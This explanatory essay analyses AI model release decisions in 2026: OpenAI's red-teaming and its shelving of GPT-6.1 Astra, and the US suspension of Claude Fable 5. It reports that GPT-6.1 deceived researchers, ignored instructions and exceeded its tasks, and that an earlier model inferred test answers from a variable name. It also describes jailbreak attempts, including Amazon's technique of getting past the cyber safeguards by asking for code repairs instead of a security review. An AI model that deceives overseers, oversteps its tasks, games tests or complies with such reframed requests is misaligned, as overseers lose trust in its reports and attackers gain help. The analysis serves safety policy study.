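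Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the system and, unlike ordinary users, could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI wanted jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable, and none of the firms found one that met its criteria. If each firm's work counts as one independent trial, as Kaur suggests for human campaigns, four failed campaigns show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that such a campaign succeeds less than 53 per cent of the time. This calculation leaves out the firms' experience and extra access, which make the result more impressive, but readers can't tell how much more without knowing how often the firms break weaker systems.

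OpenAI's advisory group based its recommendation on a longer internal report, parts of which the company withheld because they could help attackers. The leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch with different levels of access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it within days.

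In a test that asked for a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests with standard safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for verified defenders. On requests for authorised attack testing, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

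These restrictions let defenders use abilities that OpenAI doesn't trust everyone with. They also give attackers a reason to steal a defender's account, so OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security. A red team that attacks only the standard version of the model would miss the risk from stolen accounts.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,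 and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected to launch the model in October, with a major improvement in its ability to work without human help.

These results stopped a release, although a universal jailbreak hadn't stopped the release of GPT-5.5. A developer can often block a jailbreak by changing a classifier, but probably has to change the model itself to fix a tendency to deceive or exceed instructions. That tendency could affect any user, and it is a serious fault in a model designed to work alone for longer. It also makes other evidence less reliable, because researchers may not be able to trust what a deceptive model reports about its own work.

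A developer that expects a dangerous model to behave safely without constant supervision is using the model's alignment as a safeguard. OpenAI's framework therefore lists consistent instruction-following and minimal signs of deception among the claims the company could use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. If a model fails on both, its alignment has failed as a safeguard, even if its classifiers still work.

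Shelving the model was also fairly easy, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. It would have been much harder if the company had no other advanced model.

Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" what standard OpenAI applied. OpenAI can't have required an absence of misconduct, because it had released GPT-6 Astra despite that model's attacks in the UK institute's simulations. GPT-6.1 may have behaved much worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard. Readers could tell which if the company had published a limit and both models' results.

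### Choosing between release and refusal

Developers have many options between releasing a model to everyone and shelving it. They can restrict one dangerous ability, limit access to verified users, cap how much an account can do, or remove some of an agent's permissions. They can delay the launch until they have fixed and retested a weakness. They can also release the model in stages and keep attacking it between stages, as OpenAI did during the preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that it used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and planned to continue after release.

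The right option depends partly on what the tests found. If attackers can get help only with hacking, the developer can restrict that help and release the model's other capabilities. If the problem is an agent that ignores its instructions, verifying users' identities won't help much, because honest users would be at risk too. The developer would do better to limit what the agent can access or keep working on the model. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

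When the developer is unsure whether a serious weakness remains, the value of a further stage depends on what it could reveal. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the safeguards have a hole that would lead to $10 billion of harm after general release. Suppose also that two more weeks of restricted access and testing would find such a hole 60 per cent of the time, with negligible harm in the meantime. The delay would then prevent an expected $300 million of harm:

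0.05 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $300 million

The delay is worthwhile if the losses it causes, including what users lose by waiting, are smaller than that. If nobody tests anything during the two weeks, the 60 per cent falls to zero and the delay achieves nothing.

The decision can also depend on whether the harm can be stopped or undone. Suppose the hole would enable a kind of fraud that the developer could spot and stop after $200 million of losses. The same delay would then prevent only $6 million of expected harm, so releasing the model and watching it closely would probably make sense. But a later patch wouldn't undo the harm if the hole had helped someone start an epidemic. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so it should require much stronger evidence of safety than a release the developer can withdraw.

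By this reasoning, OpenAI should have restricted GPT-5.5's cyber abilities until the institute could retest the final safeguards. The institute already had the jailbreak, so trying it again should have taken far less work than finding it. The retest could have shown whether this serious weakness was still there. Most customers could have used the model for other work in the meantime.

Delaying a release can harm safety as well as sales. OpenAI argues that broad access to GPT-5.6 helps defenders, because its tests suggest that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. This supports giving defenders early access more strongly than it supports giving everyone the same access on the same day. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities,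 and compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. How long such a head start should last depends on how quickly organisations install patches, which a red team can't measure by attacking the model.

A company is likely to weigh the decision to release a model differently from the public, because it bears most of the losses from a delayed launch, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a bad release. This is the strongest reason to involve regulators or independent auditors in the decision. A government may also restrict a model after release, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

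Developers should plan how to withdraw a model before they release it. They need to know which abilities they can switch off separately, what customers would use instead, and who can order a withdrawal at night. Otherwise, they may leave a dangerous model running because turning it off would disrupt too much.

### The case against strict thresholds

Strict thresholds can give false precision. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying the link between test scores and real-world risk is still hard. The 9.5-hour threshold in the table above depends on guesses about attackers, yet a system that scored 9.4 hours would fail and one that scored 9.6 would pass.

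Tests also go out of date. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired two tests for High cybersecurity capability because models had become too good at them. It retired a biology test partly because some earlier versions of the model had inferred a hidden fact about the answers from a variable's name. A company that had permanently tied its release rule to these tests would have had to rely on meaningless scores or break the rule.

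Judgement can lead to more caution than a mechanical rule. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, scored above OpenAI's thresholds on two of four tests for High biological capability and below them on the other two. OpenAI treated it as High and applied the stronger safeguards, whereas a rule requiring scores above all four thresholds would have put it in the lower category.

A published target also encourages developers to train their models against attacks that resemble the official test. Keeping some attacks secret and bringing in new attackers for each model would reduce this problem, but would make results harder to compare over time.

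A more fundamental objection is that if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the public may end up using less safe models, and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The argument has some force, but every company can use it, and it assumes that rivals wouldn't also slow down. It is weakest against a short delay or a restriction on one ability, because the company can still compete.

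These objections are good reasons not to base the whole decision on a number, but weaker reasons to publish no number at all. A developer whose model misses a published threshold could be required to delay or restrict the model unless a named executive explains publicly why the result is misleading. An outside reviewer could check the explanation, and the developer could set a date for the next test. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.5 in April, but an executive would have had to explain publicly why a fix that the institute couldn't verify was good enough.

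## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that led the company to take the model offline for everyone. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) calls this the first use of such controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, while officials thought it threatened national security, and there was no agreed way to settle such a disagreement.

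### The evidence at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so only its safeguards stopped the public from using the model's hacking skills. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

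Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so the classifiers blocked many more requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards were still triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. With the classifiers on and no fallback to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

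Other tests did involve attackers. Participants in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. In a brief test, however, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic disclosed at launch. Anthropic didn't expect to prevent every such jailbreak, but hoped to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale.

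These results were good evidence that a universal jailbreak would be hard to find, but 1,000 hours is not much compared with the attention a popular model gets. Anthropic later described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it had 200 million users and one in 100,000 spent an hour looking for a bypass, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, twice as many as the bounty participants did.

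### Two reported bypasses

The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after the launch, when a jailbreak specialist known online as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently discussing cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used several AI agents to write the prompts. Anthropic replied that a real jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said the answers that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, publicly available information.

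Anthropic's definition makes sense for estimating risk, because a bypass that yields only textbook material does little harm. But it lets a company decide, after seeing the answers, that a bypass doesn't count. Anthropic added that a review of recent usage had found no successful circumvention, although such a review can miss attacks that the reviewers and their software don't recognise.

The Amazon researchers' report is unpublished. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to read it. Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems,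 but it complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 12 June, described the technique as identifying a small number of known, minor flaws. It did not mention that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic later acknowledged.

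### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials scheduled for another purpose. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

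Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for all users.

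Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington for talks that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

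### The case for the controls

Two months earlier, Anthropic had considered these hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Now only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using them, and Amazon had got past one of those safeguards within about two days of the launch by rewording a request. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use the same process to find weaknesses in software.

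Officials couldn't know in an afternoon how widely the technique would work. If it also worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, many people might have copied it before Anthropic had a fix. A serious cyberattack might be harder to recover from than a suspension, since Anthropic could restore the model later. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argues that a bypass to a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

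Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a stronger claim from some officials, that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If true, this would have justified very fast action, but the officials published no evidence for it, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

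In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complains that Anthropic distributed the model knowing that a jailbreak could happen. Every developer knows this about its own models, so the objection would rule out almost any release. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* warns of difficult negotiations if the government insists on models that nobody can break, although it also quotes Amodei's 2023 remark that "a jailbreak could be life or death".

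The jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its approved users already had the model without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, so a way past those safeguards gave them nothing new. Concern about who those users were explains the order better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says the White House didn't mention Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak. But a restriction based on nationality fits that concern much better than it fits a jailbreak, which an American criminal could have used just as easily.

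### The case that this was ordinary defensive work

Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. At least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout the suspension. If Anthropic is right, attackers could have got these results from another model, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm.

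Moussouris doesn't think the researchers' finding was a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she argues that a model has to help with this to be useful to them. In her view, nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and trying would only make the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but she told The Atlantic that the company isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also serves on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

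About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report. Many of the signers know from their own work what other models can do, so their signatures are better evidence of that than of what Amazon found.

Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in the report, not everything the technique might have found. Models that do equally well at finding easy flaws may differ on harder ones. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, so the important question was whether a request for repairs would also have led it to flaws that weaker models miss.

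Testers could have checked this by asking the public version of Fable 5 to repair code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 doesn't. If Fable 5 had found no more of these flaws than Opus 4.8, the government would have had little reason to worry about this technique. If it had found as many as Mythos 5, weaker models' ability to find the easy flaws would have been irrelevant. Anthropic's account of the case describes no such test.

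The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the finding. The company says that the technique reached only into the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless, but it also lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. One possible explanation is that testing a fix sometimes means repeating the attack to see whether it still works. The same script could then serve a defender or an attacker, and a classifier could not easily distinguish their requests.

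### The fix and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts the 99 per cent figure is based on or how well the classifier handles other ways of disguising the same request.

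The safety margin was already large, and the new classifier in effect widened it. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests Fable 5 now blocked. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could block the behaviour but largely right that blocking it would hinder defenders. By September Anthropic had changed its policy. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic lets that model look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to the disputed behaviour. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low, but it doesn't show who was right in June, because attackers' tools had improved since then.

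The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because its own testers praised the old safeguards even though Amazon's researchers had got past them.

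Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell them about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
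- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Earlier access could give officials time to examine a bypass before millions of people use the model. But the government had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had known the release date and hadn't objected. None of the four commitments specifies how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer has to take a model offline, or how long the developer has to fix the jailbreak.

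### A narrow bypass and no rule for it

The bounty result and the Amazon finding are compatible, because the bounty participants found no universal jailbreak and Amazon found a narrow one, which gets one kind of help. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and its launch evidence never implied that Fable 5 had none. Another 10,000 hours of searching for universal jailbreaks would not have shown officials how many narrow ones existed or what the worst of them could do.

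Tests built around harmful requests are also likely to miss a bypass of this kind. Honest programmers often ask models to repair code, so a tester might see such a request answered and not think to record a failure. Before launching a model, a developer should therefore report the most serious partial bypasses that testers found, what each one unlocked and how long it took to find. Anthropic disclosed the UK institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak, but readers of the launch announcement couldn't tell what the institute had got the model to do.

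When the Amazon finding reached the government, neither side had a standard to apply. Anthropic admitted afterwards that governments had no agreed basis for deciding when to act. The severity scale it then proposed would put the finding at the lowest level if the capability gain were zero, but the two sides disagreed about that gain. They would have needed an agreed way to measure it, preferably with someone other than Anthropic doing the measuring.

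They also needed a rule about what to do while the measurement was under way. For example, it might have given CAISI two days to reproduce the bypass on harder flaws while Anthropic sent all requests to repair or test code to Opus 4.8. This would have annoyed programmers, but other customers could have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic already had the necessary fallback system. On the public evidence, a temporary restriction like this would have been reasonable, but withdrawing both models for everyone was not.

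The withdrawal harmed security as well as Anthropic's business. For two weeks or more, Project Glasswing's members lost Mythos 5, their strongest tool for finding flaws in their own software, while attackers could still use every other model on the market. Fortune reports that politicians around the world were alarmed and that calls for countries to have their own AI grew louder. The episode may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. A company that reports a minor flaw in a partner's model now has to consider that the government might shut the model down, and developers may become more reluctant to let partners test their models. But developers will probably take such reports more seriously.

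The legal basis was doubtful too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines the difficulty of treating access to a model as an export. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

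### What remains undisclosed

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. Eight days later, when Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, Axios reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

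| Undisclosed fact | What would strengthen the case for the controls | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of Amazon's report | The technique also worked on flaws that weaker models miss | It worked only on easy flaws |
| What the other five companies told officials | They had found separate bypasses or got help with whole attacks | They were repeating Amazon's concern |
| What the government tested before 12 June | Its experts reproduced the bypass and got dangerous results | Nobody in government had tried it |
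| When Anthropic learned of the finding, and how it replied | It had enough time and detail to act, and declined | It had only hours, or too little detail |
| The evidence that a China-linked group had access to Mythos | The access was real and continuing | The suspicion was mistaken, or the access had already ended |

The evidence about China could justify restricting Mythos 5 even if the jailbreak was trivial, but it would not show how strong Fable 5's safeguards are. Amazon's report is the most important evidence on that question. Amazon could publish a list of the flaws it used, with how hard each was to find and which models found it, and leave out the prompts and exploit code. Attackers would learn little from the list, because the press has already described the technique and Anthropic has blocked it.
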